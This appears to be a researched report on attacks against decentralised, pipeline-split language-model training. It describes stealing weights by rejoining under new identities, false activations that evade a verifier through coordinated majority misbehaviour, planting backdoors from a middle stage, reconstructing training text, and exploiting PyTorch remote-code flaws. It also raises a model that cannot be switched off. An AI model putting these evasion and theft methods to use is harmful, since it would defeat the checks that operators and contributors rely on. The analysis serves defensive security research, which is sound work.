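# Security threats to training a large model split across many participants' machines

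## How a model is trained in parts by people who do not trust each other

A large language model is a long chain of layers, each made up mostly of big tables of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these weights over many thousands of small steps until the model predicts the next word of a text well. Companies usually do this in one datacentre, on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that a single operator owns and monitors. In split training, the organisers instead divide the model into blocks of layers and give each block to a machine that belongs to somebody else. The machines exchange intermediate results over the internet.

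Splitting a model across many machines lets participants train one that is too large for their individual machines. One gaming GPU cannot hold a model of 100 billion parameters, but it can hold a few of its layers. However, the owner of a machine can read and change whatever passes through it, and in a run that anyone may join, the organisers hardly know who the owners are.

A participant is a person or organisation that contributes machines. A node is one of those machines, and a participant may run several. A stage is a block of consecutive layers that one node holds, and the replicas of a stage are the nodes that hold the same block but process different text.

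The running example is a pool of 1,000 nodes training a model split into 32 stages, with 10 replicas of each stage. That makes 320 places, and the other 680 nodes wait in reserve. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) assumes a surplus of this kind and random placement. The attacker in the example owns 10 nodes, or 1% of the pool, and therefore holds about three of the 320 places at any moment.

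### One batch, forward and back

A batch of text enters at stage 1. The node there turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and runs the lists through its layers. The output, called an activation, is a grid with one row per token. The node sends it to one of the ten nodes that hold stage 2, which runs its own layers and sends a new activation to stage 3, and so on. Stage 32 turns the last activation into a prediction of each next token and compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was.

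Then the traffic reverses. Stage 32 works out how its input should have differed for the loss to come out lower, and sends that correction, the activation gradient, to the node that handled stage 31. Write h₁₆ for the activation that stage 17 received, h₁₇ for the one it produced, θ₁₇ for its weights and g₁₇ for the activation gradient now arriving from stage 18. The node at stage 17 makes two calculations:

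weight gradient = g₁₇ · ∂h₁₇/∂θ₁₇

g₁₆ = g₁₇ · ∂h₁₇/∂h₁₆

The node uses the weight gradient to change its own weights, and this gradient stays inside the stage. Stage 17 sends the other result, g₁₆, to stage 16. Both results depend on g₁₇, so a false g₁₇ from stage 18 corrupts stage 17's update and everything stage 17 sends back.

The last step is averaging. The ten replicas of stage 17 have each processed different text, so their weight gradients differ. In the textbook version, the replicas average these gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps their weights identical.

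Home internet connections make the textbook version slow, so real systems modify it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run called Pluralis-8B in which each replica updated its weights from its own gradients. Every 20 steps the replicas averaged 5% of their weights, so a full round took 400 steps. A defender has to know which version is in use, because a filter for suspicious weight gradients is useless if the nodes never exchange them. Activations are also large. One 4,096-token sequence produces 671 megabits of them, which take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second link. The system behind the run, also called Agora, builds the model so that its activations fit in a much smaller space, which cuts this traffic a hundredfold.

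### Whole copies or pieces

Splitting a model by layers is called pipeline parallelism. In data parallelism, which is older and simpler, every node holds the entire model and trains on different text. Most split runs combine the two by dividing the model into stages, each a group of layers, and copying each stage onto several nodes.

Under pure data parallelism, the whole model must fit on the smallest machine the organisers will accept. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz cites a 72-billion-parameter run in which every peer needed eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, at roughly $50 an hour, which few volunteers have. Every participant also has a full copy of the model from the first day and so has no need to steal it.

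Pipeline parallelism means that no node has to hold the whole model in memory or receives a full copy of it, but it makes cheating harder to detect. When nodes hold the same weights, an operator can compare their weight gradients and spot an outlier. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single pipeline allows no such comparison, so a stage that receives a grid of zeros from the previous stage has to accept it. Running ten replicas of the pipeline makes some comparison possible again, but it is less reliable because each replica processes different text, and activations vary more with the text than gradients do.

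Splitting the model also exposes more batches to an attacker. In a data-parallel run, an attacker who controls 1% of the nodes processes about 1% of the batches. In the running example, every batch passes through 32 nodes, so if routing is random, the chance that at least one of them belongs to that attacker is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%.

### Joining, leaving and finding a route

Volunteers' machines come and go, so a fixed chain of 32 of them would soon break. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that later systems built on. SWARM gives each batch a temporary, randomised pipeline with one node from each stage, and rebalances the pipelines when nodes fail. The test was modest by current standards, using a model with 1 billion shared parameters (about 13 billion before sharing) on cheap GPUs that the cloud provider could take back at any time.

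Separate machines called trainer nodes do the routing. A trainer holds no weights and needs no GPU. It picks a piece of text, sends it to a stage-1 node, gets the activation back, forwards it to a stage-2 node, and so on. After the last stage, it follows the same route in reverse. If a node does not respond, the trainer tries another. Because all traffic between stages passes through trainers, *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes them as the place for a verifier, a trusted machine that inspects what the stages send each other.

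That convenience may not last, because the current design, described in Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, has no trainers. Stage-1 nodes start the batches themselves, and each node picks the next node and sends its activation there directly. A central service keeps a list of the nodes present but doesn't handle any batches. Anyone who wants to inspect the traffic has to add back a point that it passes through.

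Joining takes longer than leaving. In Pluralis-8B, a gatekeeper service checked each newcomer's hardware and software and assigned it to whichever stage was short of capacity. The newcomer downloaded that stage's weights, absorbed the other replicas' averages for 400 steps, and then processed real batches for 100 steps without influencing the average. At about 50 seconds a step, the newcomer waited roughly seven hours before it could influence the average. This delays a saboteur who wants to corrupt the average, but it doesn't stop a thief, who already has a slightly stale copy of the stage's weights when the wait begins.

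The queue slowed everyone down. The run admitted at most 60 outside nodes at a time, and clients that got in had typically waited 5.8 hours. Of the 208 admitted clients, 106 were admitted again later. So ordinary volunteers leave and come back, just as a thief would to collect a model one stage at a time.

### What has run in public

Most of the public information about this kind of training comes from Pluralis, a research company, and Macrocosmos. Macrocosmos's system, IOTA, runs on Bittensor, a network that rewards contributors through a blockchain. The technical primer *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes the system.

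| Run | When | Parameters | Text processed | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOTA's first run | June 2025 | 15 billion (target) | Failed almost at once | Anyone |
| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion tokens | Anyone with a 16 GB consumer GPU |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone with a 24 GB GPU from an approved list, 80 GB of RAM and a fast connection |
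| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | No outsiders |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion tokens | Pluralis's community of contributors |

Node0 was the first of these to work. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports 303 active participants and more than 1,700 GPUs over just more than three weeks. The project's own description, *node0*, gives the entry requirement. Pluralis-8B ran for much longer and drew 330 contributor nodes, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes Pluralis-13B as a systems test of the design without trainers. In November 2026, Pluralis wrote that it was conducting more open runs.

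Unlike the other runs, Orion-100B, IOTA's largest, had no untrusted participants, so it provides good evidence about the system's speed but none about its security. It used 48 rented GPUs in five American datacentres, with 16 stages and 3 replicas, and stopped after about two days to save money. Cruz describes the run as a proof that the system works at that scale and says that opening it to untrusted participants is a later step.

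Contributors to Pluralis-8B could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 transformer blocks. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, kept four nodes in every middle stage, and saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, so the company had all the pieces of the model. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but that holds only for the contributors. Anyone judging a similar run should ask who operates the first and last stages and who can read the stored checkpoints before asking about the volunteers.

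### Why surviving crashes is not enough

All these systems tolerate failure well, but that does not make them secure. Avraham and colleagues tested this tolerance on a 1-billion-parameter model by making nodes hang, disappear in the middle of a transfer, or fail in every averaging round. Training slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes were completing their rounds, and it recovered once the faulty nodes were gone.

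Each of those failures is a missing message, which a timeout can detect, and training can then continue without it. A timeout cannot detect a malicious node that sends a grid of the right shape, on time, with the wrong numbers in it. In 2024, Lu and colleagues criticized earlier research for dealing with machines that break but ignoring those that deliberately send wrong results.

Some of the mechanisms for coping with weak nodes would also help a dishonest one. Agora's trainers send more batches to nodes that answer quickly, and a node can answer very quickly if it makes up its results. The averaging step gives more weight to replicas that have processed more samples, based on each node's own count. A node must quit after failing two of its last three averaging rounds, but this check runs on the node itself, where a malicious owner can delete it. The operator can refuse to renew a node's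 credentials, but must first work out which node is responsible, which is hard in a pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that a small corruption can grow as it passes through later layers and first become visible several stages downstream, at an honest participant's node.

The public runs had one defence against malicious participants, the gatekeeper's check that a newcomer is running an unmodified copy of the software. Snewin calls Node0's version of this check a weak form of verification, which seems fair because the check runs against a machine somebody else controls. Avraham and colleagues concede that, after admission, the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that a node does its work. Pluralis' undated *Overview* page for Agora lists defence against adversarial peers as future work, "not yet implemented".

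How much this matters in practice is debatable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* lists trust as an added difficulty, but not one likely to prevent training at scale, and treats slow connections as the more important problem. Pluralis-8B gives that view some support, since its loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run. But IOTA's first run, which was open to anyone and offered rewards, collapsed almost immediately. Cruz blames a combination of overload and adversarial attacks but does not say how much each contributed. One collapse is limited evidence, though it does show that attackers turn up when there is something to gain.

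### What there is to attack

An attacker can go after five things:

- The weights: a participant who gathers a copy of every stage has the whole model, including one whose builders meant to recover their costs by charging for access.
- The training, which false activations or gradients can slow down or ruin.
- The payments. Where a run pays for work, the cheapest strategy is to claim the work without doing it, and even Pluralis-8B gave its contributors a score and a ranking.
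- The model's behaviour, if somebody uses a stage to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.
- The data: activations and gradients derive from the training text, and a node that receives them can try to work backwards to what the text was.

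## Deciding whom to defend against

No single defence covers all five targets, so the organisers of a run have to decide which attackers to plan for. A threat model records that decision by listing what the attacker can do, what the attacker knows and whom the defenders trust. Studies of split training use very different threat models, and a defence that works under one may fail under another.

### The choices to make

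An insider runs at least one node and receives activations and gradients as part of training, while an outsider has only a network connection. Encrypting the links between nodes keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but it doesn't stop an insider, whose node has the key.

Insiders can be curious or malicious. A curious node ("honest but curious") does all its work correctly but keeps a copy of what it handles, so checking its output will not expose it. An active attacker sends false numbers or alters weights, which leaves errors that a check could find. Lu and colleagues treat the curious attacker as the less sophisticated of the two, which is doubtful because sending a grid of zeros takes no skill, while turning activations back into text can take a specially trained model.

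Attackers may also work together. For theft, a coalition is equivalent to one attacker who owns all its nodes, and Long and colleagues count it that way. Ten people with one node each who pool their copies are as dangerous as the attacker in the running example. For sabotage, coordination brings a further advantage, because similar false numbers sent by several replicas at the same moment can look like a genuine change in the data.

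A node's place in the pipeline also matters. Only the first and last stages handle the text itself, so an attacker at a middle stage has less to exploit.

Training runs differ in what is public. Long and colleagues design for a run whose code, architecture and data may all be open, with the weights as the only secret. When a company fine-tunes a published model, training it further on the company's own documents, the data are secret but anyone can download the starting weights.

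### Five attackers compared

*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) studies a curious node that tries to reconstruct the private text in a fine-tuning run. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious node that plants a backdoor during fine-tuning. The table compares the two papers' assumptions with those of three studies from the previous section.

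| Study | Attacker | What the attacker knows | Whom the defenders trust | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Any middle stage, curious or active | The whole framework and most training details | First and last stages | Malicious first and last stages |
| Dai and colleagues | One middle stage, curious | Its own layers and traffic, and the public starting model | The other stages | Tampering, collusion, training from scratch |
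| Long and colleagues | A small share of all nodes, under changing identities | Code and data | Links between nodes, checks on work, most participants | Side channels, false activations |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Fewer than half the replicas of each stage, active | In one test, how the detector works | Verifiers, first and last stages, every node during the warm-up | Dishonest verifiers, false weights in the averaging step, backdoors, data theft |
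| Ersoy and colleagues | One middle stage, active | The public starting model and the exact division into stages | The other stages | Malicious first and last stages |

When a paper assumes a weak attacker, a successful attack is more worrying, but a successful defence is less reassuring. Almost any participant could carry out an attack that requires holding only one middle stage and doesn't require seeing the text. The attacks described by Dai and colleagues and by Ersoy and colleagues deserve attention because they assume attackers with modest abilities.

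Dai and colleagues criticise Lu and colleagues for unrealistically assuming that an attacker can control any stage, and add that the organisers would probably notice the tampering. All three also worked on the earlier paper, so they are partly criticising their own work. The criticism is reasonable as a comment on the attack, but it gives defenders little reassurance, because under random placement the organisers cannot know which middle stage an attacker will get and have to prepare for any of them.

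Both fine-tuning attacks need a public starting model. The data thief uses it to learn how activations relate to text, and the other attacker uses it to prepare the backdoor in advance. Ersoy and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows exactly which layers the stage contains, though they note that an attacker could, with extra work, prepare a version for every possible stage.

They think a public model is the only practical option, because nobody can train a proprietary model this way without exposing it or using cryptography that requires very heavy computation. Long and colleagues try to show otherwise with their design. A run that starts from random weights gives these attackers no public model to practise on, unless the organisers publish checkpoints during training.

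Long and colleagues make two large assumptions: that links between nodes are secure and authenticated, and that a working check ensures participants send valid activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues are trying to develop such a check, under assumptions of their own. Long and colleagues also ran their experiments on a single machine and left out side channels, which leak information through the way a computation runs, such as its timing or its traces in a processor's cache, instead of through its output. Their design hides from each node which stage it holds, but response times might reveal it.

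The assumed size of the attacker differs even more. Long and colleagues assume an attacker with between 0.001% and 1% of the pool. Dolatabadi and colleagues test their detector with 25% to 37.5% of the nodes in a stage malicious, and defend this as standard practice, citing eight earlier papers that assumed between 19% and 47%. Although both studies come from Pluralis, combining the two defences can't be assumed to give the protection of both, because the weight protection depends on a far smaller attacker than the detector's tests allow for.

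### Who has to be honest

The first and last stages are the ones researchers most often leave out of their threat models. Lu and colleagues call them "absolutely trustworthy" because they belong to the owner of the data and the labels. Dolatabadi and colleagues assign the first layer and the last two to honest nodes. A malicious first stage could feed poisoned text into the pipeline, and a malicious last stage could compute the loss against the wrong labels. In either case the middle stages would do correct work on bad input, and a check between them could easily miss the attack. Ersoy and colleagues exclude both stages because an attacker there could manipulate prompts directly, which resembles attacks that other researchers had already described.

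Most organisers have the resources to run the end stages themselves. These stages take up 20 of the 320 places in the running example. This also keeps those layers away from volunteers who might copy them. However, everyone then has to trust the organisers with the text, and none of these five studies offers a defence against a dishonest end stage for runs without a trusted central party.

Dolatabadi and colleagues require much more trust than that. All traffic between stages must pass through their verifiers, and the run must begin with only honest nodes so that the verifiers can record what normal traffic looks like. In the main tests, this warm-up took 1,000 of 5,000 steps. In their example, a 40-layer model starts on 40 of the operator's own nodes, and the public can then host seven more replicas of each layer, which would leave the operator with 12.5% of the 320 nodes.

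They argue that an operator can easily afford to run the verifiers too, since the work needs no GPU. They estimate that each verifier costs about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a machine that can hold one stage of a 4-billion-parameter model.

The verifier's power is a harder problem. It reads everything that crosses its boundary and decides which nodes to ban. When it suspects a node, it replaces the gradients going back along that pipeline with a stored average. A dishonest verifier could use the same powers to expel honest nodes or steer the training, and participants would have little chance of noticing because the system deliberately hides these substitutions. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave volunteer verifiers to future work and say that these verifiers would require proper authentication. Authentication would confirm a verifier's identity without showing that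 it is honest.

All five studies treat the organisers as defenders. A volunteer might reasonably see them as a possible threat, since they choose the software that runs on the volunteer's machine and decide who gets credit for the work.

### When honest nodes are the majority

The detector compares each node's output with what its stage normally produces, so it works only if fewer than half of the replicas in every stage are malicious. When more than half of a stage's nodes look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a natural change in the data and stops flagging them. An attacker who controls most of a stage's nodes could therefore avoid detection by making them all misbehave at the same time.

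Even when most nodes in the whole pool are honest, random placement can leave a stage without an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a lemma about how many malicious nodes a run can tolerate before this becomes likely. Its variables are the number of stages (S), the number of replicas of each stage (R), the number of malicious nodes among the S × R places (b), and the probability of failure that the organisers accept (e).

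The proof treats each place as malicious with probability q = b/(SR), independently of the others. A stage then has qR malicious nodes on average, and it loses its honest majority if the actual number reaches R/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, gives

probability that one stage fails ≤ exp(−2R(1/2 − q)²)

The probability that any of the S stages fails is at most S times as large. Setting that total to at most e and solving for b gives the lemma:

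b ≤ S(R/2 − √((R/2) ln(S/e)))

With 32 stages and an accepted risk of 1%, ln(S/e) = ln(3,200) ≈ 8.07. With ten replicas, the expression in brackets is 5 − √(5 × 8.07), or about −1.35. Because this is negative, the lemma gives no guarantee against even one malicious node. With 100 replicas, the expression is 50 − 20.09 = 29.91, and the run tolerates about 957 malicious nodes out of 3,200.

| Replicas per stage | Places in the run | Malicious nodes tolerated | Share of places |
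|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | No guarantee | None |
| 17 | 544 | 6 | 1% |
| 20 | 640 | 32 | 5% |
| 50 | 1,600 | 345 | 22% |
| 100 | 3,200 | 957 | 30% |

The bound is positive only when R exceeds 2 ln(S/e), which here means at least 17 replicas. Adding replicas helps a great deal because chance variation matters less in a large group.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small groups, so a run with ten replicas may be safe even though the inequality doesn't guarantee it. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities shows that, at the same 1% risk, a run with 32 stages and ten replicas can tolerate about 22 malicious nodes in its 320 places, or 7%. The attacker in the running example would need five nodes in one stage, and the chance of that in a single random placement is less than one in a million.

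Most of Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests used eight replicas per stage, too few for the lemma to give any guarantee. The harsher of these put exactly three malicious nodes in each stage that was open to attack, but chance would not spread them so evenly. If 37.5% of the nodes were malicious and placed at random, more than 99% of placements would leave at least one of the 13 open stages without an honest majority. The tests are good evidence of how the detector performs when every stage has an honest majority, but a run of that size could not safely admit so many attackers.

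Placement also has to be random in practice. If a gatekeeper fills the emptiest stages first, as in Pluralis-8B, an attacker who could drive honest nodes out of one stage would be more likely to take their places. Each arrival is also placed anew, so a participant who keeps rejoining under new names gets more chances than the lemma allows for.

Even a large majority of honest replicas does not protect the averaging step, because a malicious replica can send correct activations to the next stage and still contribute false weights or weight gradients to the average. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave defending against this to existing methods from data parallelism.

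### Attackers outside the run

None of the five studies tests an attack by an outsider, although a public run has to accept connections from strangers. An outsider who taps an unencrypted link between two stages gets the activations and gradients that cross it, much as a curious node would, but not that node's weights. If the link also lacks authentication, the outsider can change the numbers in transit, and the receiving node will attribute the altered numbers to its neighbour.

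Interception would also undermine Long and colleagues' protection of the weights. In their design, neighbouring stages regularly exchange secret matrices that make copies from different times incompatible. Anyone who had copies of the stages and a recording of all those matrices could fit the copies together. A verifier that relays the matrices could record them too, so organisers who combine the two defences have to trust their verifiers with the model as well as with the training.

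Encryption and authentication deal with most of this, and an observer can then see only the size and timing of messages. They do not stop flooding, in which an attacker sends a service so many requests that it cannot handle the real ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues list flooding among the threats to split training but do not study it. The obvious targets are the few central services, such as the gatekeeper. Long and colleagues require every applicant to prove that they have at least one machine able to run a stage, which would make it expensive to fill a queue with fake applicants. This requirement would not stop an attacker from overloading the gatekeeper's connection.

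Volunteers' home connections are targets too, since nodes that exchange data directly can learn each other's addresses. Suppose an attacker controls one of the ten replicas of a stage and floods eight of the honest ones with traffic until they drop out. The attacker then controls one of the remaining two, so there is no longer an honest majority. Reserve nodes would eventually replace the missing ones, but only after completing the waiting period for newcomers.

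The most serious outside threat is a flaw that lets a stranger run code on somebody else's node. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has features for training across several machines, but they were never meant for the open internet, and the project's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, restricts them to internal communication. For speed, they send messages unencrypted, have no authorisation and accept connections from anywhere. The policy warns that anyone with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started the program.

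Several entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concern PyTorch's framework for remote procedure calls, with which one machine asks another to run a function. According to *CVE-2024-5480* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 2.2.2 did not properly check which functions a caller requested, so an attacker could run commands on the other machine. SecurityWeek's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* reported the flaw to a wider audience. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480*, which tracks changes to such entries, shows that the entry originally had a severity score of 10, the maximum, and that the organisation responsible for it later rejected or withdrew it.

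Two related reports met a similar response. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) describes a weakness in how PyTorch versions up to 2.3.1 turn received data back into program objects. GitLab later withdrew the advisory because it describes "known functionality". OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) covers another weakness of this type, in versions up to 2.4.1, and notes that several parties dispute it, saying the behaviour is intended. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists the same weakness in *CVE-2024-48063* as unfixed and unimportant, and calls it a non-issue because PyTorch documents the feature as internal-only.

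These decisions make sense for a datacentre, where only the operator's own machines can reach the network, but they leave public runs that use the same features exposed. The dispute was over whether the behaviour counts as a flaw, and installing the latest version doesn't make the features safe for strangers to reach. A security scan that looks only for accepted CVE entries may also miss the problem.

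An outsider who can run code on honest nodes can copy their weights and make them send false results. The outsider then becomes an insider who controls every vulnerable node, so a threat model that limits the attacker to 1% of the pool no longer applies. If the verifiers or the gatekeeper run the same software, the attacker may gain control of them too.

None of these records shows that a public run was vulnerable. They concern PyTorch's own framework, whereas SWARM builds on a separate library called Hivemind. Someone assessing a run should find out which software accepts connections from strangers, whether its developers meant it to, and what else an intruder could reach from the account running that software.

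## Estimating whether a returning participant can collect the whole model

Copying one stage takes no skill, since the owner of a node can save its weights to disk. According to Snewin, each layer in Node0 came with 2.4 GB of weights and training state, which takes about a minute and a half to download at 200 megabits per second. In the running example, the thief must then obtain the other 31 stages.

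### Why some projects keep the weights secret

Many runs don't need to guard against a participant collecting the whole model. One is Hivemind, the volunteer project whose library SWARM builds on. Anyone may take its trained weights when training ends, as Long (2024) notes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, so a thief would gain only an early copy. Data-parallel runs can't keep the weights from participants. Cruz puts INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience and Covenant-72B in this group, and Fortune (2025) reported that most attempts at decentralised training work this way. Even Pluralis Research has run one, described in *RL Post-Training on Macs*, in which every Mac regularly downloads the whole of an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Such runs still have to guard against sabotage and backdoors.

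The case for secrecy is economic and comes mainly from Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis. He argues that volunteers will never supply enough hardware. Folding@home, which borrows idle computers for biology research, peaked at about 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations a second) in March 2020, with more than two million devices. Meta alone planned to own GPUs worth about 350 exaFLOPS by the end of 2024. Bitcoin, which pays its miners, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what Meta's GPUs would use. That comparison shows how much electricity a reward can attract, but it is weaker evidence about GPUs because Bitcoin mining involves none of the arithmetic that training needs.

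*Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) rejects paying contributors a flat rate per unit of computation, because the organisers would need the money before they had a model to sell, and contributors would have no reason to care whether the model was good. Long's alternative, Protocol Learning, gives contributors part-ownership of the model. They receive credentials in proportion to their work, and each credential entitles its holder to one use of the model. Contributors can sell their credentials, and when a buyer uses one, the system issues a new one to the contributors.

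These credentials are valuable only if nobody can run the model elsewhere. A thief with all the weights could host the model in a single datacentre, which is cheaper than running it across the internet, and would have no training costs to recover. Long's *A Third Path* (2025) adds that a thief could use the copy privately, which the contributors might never discover.

This is a good argument for secrecy in runs that sell access, but it doesn't show that every paid run needs it, since IOTA already rewards its contributors through Bittensor, a source of money outside the model. There is also little to steal yet. According to Epoch AI, even the largest decentralised models use about a thousand times less compute than centralised training, so most thieves would do better to download a published model.

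Secrecy also makes the public less safe, which Long calls the No-Off Problem. A model that exists only in pieces keeps running as long as enough nodes stay online, and Long and colleagues concede that outsiders could not inspect its weights. As one remedy for a dangerous run, Long considers having outsiders join it repeatedly and submit bad gradients.

### Measuring how well a model is protected

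Long and colleagues measure protection with the excludability ratio. Let M be the model trained in the run and M′ an equivalent model that an attacker obtains. Equivalent means that the two perform within a chosen tolerance, for instance 0.5 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Then

excludability ratio = compute needed to obtain M′ / compute needed to train M from scratch

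The numerator includes the compute the attacker uses to take part in the run, plus any further training afterwards. If the code and data are public, anyone can repeat the whole run, which gives a ratio of 1. An intruder who copies every stage from the operator's storage uses almost no compute, so the ratio is close to 0.

Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 would very likely put the model out of an attacker's reach, but that depends on the size of the run. A tenth of a $100 million run is $10 million, which would stop most people but not a large company. A tenth of a $400,000 run is $40,000, which many small firms could afford. The ratio is also based on the best known attack, so a better one could lower it.

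### The odds of a full set

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. Long and colleagues call the version used for theft a piecewise Sybil attack. The attacker joins, copies whichever stage of the model the organisers assign, leaves, and returns under a new name, and repeats this until it has copied every stage.

To work out the odds, suppose that the organisers repeatedly refill all the places at random from the pool. The attacker owns a share p of the pool and so gets any particular place with probability p. Stage 17 has R places, and the attacker misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^R. Over T reassignments, the chance of missing stage 17 every time is (1 − p)^(RT), so the chance of having held it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^(RT). The attacker needs all S stages, and treating them as independent gives

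chance of a full set = [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

In the running example, p is 0.01, R is 10 and S is 32. After 38 reassignments, an attacker with ten of the 1,000 nodes has held any given stage with probability 1 − 0.99³⁸⁰, or about 0.978, and all 32 stages, and so the whole model, with probability 0.978³², or about 0.49.

| Reassignments | Places held so far, on average | Chance of a full set | Approximation (pRT)^S |
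|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 4 billion |
| 10 | 32 | 1 in 2 million | 1 |
| 20 | 64 | 1% | 4 billion |
| 30 | 96 | 20% | Over 1,000 trillion |
| 38 | 122 | 49% | Larger still |
| 50 | 160 | 81% | Larger still |

The stages are not quite independent, because ten nodes can't occupy more than ten places at once. The estimate at 38 reassignments is still 49% after accounting for this.

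The last column tests an approximation. When pRT is small, 1 − (1 − p)^(RT) is close to pRT, so Long and colleagues simplify the formula to (pRT)^S. They conclude that even a small attacker can succeed once T reaches about 1/(pR), which is ten reassignments in the example. The true chance at that point is less than one in a million, because the attacker has held 32 places on average, as many as there are stages, and would need almost no repeats to have a full set.

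Long and colleagues state that the approximation needs the product pRT to be far below 1, but at T = 1/(pR) it equals 1. For larger T, the result exceeds 1 and can't be a probability. Even at five reassignments, the approximation is nearly 2,000 times too high, because a modest error for each stage compounds across 32 stages.

Setting the full formula to one half gives a better rule for small p:

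reassignments for even odds ≈ (ln S + 0.37) / (pR)

With 32 stages, the numerator is about 3.8, so the attacker needs roughly four times the time Long and colleagues suggest. The attacker's odds of having the whole model after ten reassignments are therefore much lower, but this should not reassure a defender much.

Under this rule, splitting the model more finely helps little, since going from 32 stages to 64 adds only about seven reassignments. Halving the attacker's share doubles the time. Adding replicas makes an honest majority in every stage more likely, but it also gives the attacker more places to occupy. If the attacker keeps 1% of the pool, going from ten replicas to 100 cuts the number of reassignments needed from 38 to about four.

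### How long it takes and what it costs

Long and colleagues consider the theft almost certain in practice because T can reach millions or billions of steps. That conclusion would follow if the organisers reshuffled the nodes among stages at every step. But in a public run, a participant normally gets a new stage only by leaving and rejoining, so T counts readmissions rather than training steps.

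If each reassignment takes 5.8 hours, the typical wait in Pluralis-8B, the attacker with ten nodes has an even chance of collecting the whole model within about nine days, well within that run's 40 days. An attacker with one node would need about 384 reassignments, or 93 days, and would have only about a 0.1% chance of finishing within the run's 40 days. With three replicas and 100 stages, an attacker with 0.001% of the pool, the smallest share Long and colleagues consider, would need about 166,000 reassignments, taking more than a century at this pace.

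At Cruz's price of $1.25 an hour for a rented A100 GPU, ten nodes cost about $2,800 for nine days, while the 320 working nodes cost $384,000 for 40 days. The excludability ratio is therefore about 0.007, far below the suggested threshold of 0.1. If the run pays contributors, the thief also earns back some of the money.

The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of collecting it widens for larger models. Orion-100B processed about 9,000 tokens a second on 48 GPUs. Training its 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens at that speed would take about seven years and cost about $3.7 million. If a public run had the same 16 stages and assigned newcomers at random, one GPU would have even odds of collecting every stage after 50 admissions. At 5.8 hours per admission, the GPU time would cost less than $400.

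In Pluralis-8B, a node placed at random in one of the five stages open to contributors each time it joined would have had a 52% chance of collecting all five after ten admissions, which would have taken about two and a half days of queueing. It would still have lacked the first and last stages. According to Pluralis Research's dashboard, contributors supplied only 8% of the run's total compute, but that figure is a poor guide to how much of the model they could copy, because even the slowest contributor received a complete stage.

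### What changes the odds

The formula assumes that old copies stay useful, but during training they go stale because the other stages keep changing. In the running example, nine days is nearly 16,000 training steps at Pluralis-8B's pace. A sensible thief would keep only the newest copy of each stage, and at even odds those copies would be about two days old on average.

Some mismatch is harmless. Snewin writes that Node0 let newcomers join with weights up to five rounds old, and that its checkpoints combined stages that had reached different step counts. But five rounds is very different from two days, so Node0's experience can't show how well a model assembled from copies that old would work. Long and colleagues point out that weights change most early in training. A thief can therefore wait until late in the run, or until training has finished and the model is in use. Once training ends,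 the weights stop changing and copies no longer go stale, so the weights must stay secret for as long as the model earns money.

Organisers can also stop reshuffling machines between stages. Long and colleagues propose that each machine keep its first stage permanently, and mention a stricter rule that confines all of a participant's nodes to one stage. Either rule would stop the attacker in the example, provided the organisers can recognise a returning machine or participant.

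Returning participants are hard to recognise. Contributors to Pluralis's current system need an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Pluralis Research's *Quick Start* explains how to open one with an email address and how to rent a GPU. *Running Agora*, also from Pluralis Research, tells contributors to keep a key file if they want to preserve their history when they rejoin. Someone who came back with a new key, a new account and a different rented machine would presumably look like a new person. According to Avraham and colleagues, the gatekeeper can bar a node or an entire identity for misbehaviour, but a thief who does all the assigned work gives it no grounds to do so.

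Agora assigns newcomers to the emptiest stages first, so a thief who leaves stage 12 creates a shortage there and, if nobody else moves, is likely to be sent back. A thief with several nodes can avoid this by keeping one in each stage already copied, so that shortages arise elsewhere. Copying the whole model this way could take fewer attempts than it would under random placement.

Participants in Agora can also tell which stage their node holds, unlike those in Long and colleagues' design, because nodes in Pluralis' current system announce themselves under names that include their stage. A thief can therefore label every copy by stage and see which stages are missing.

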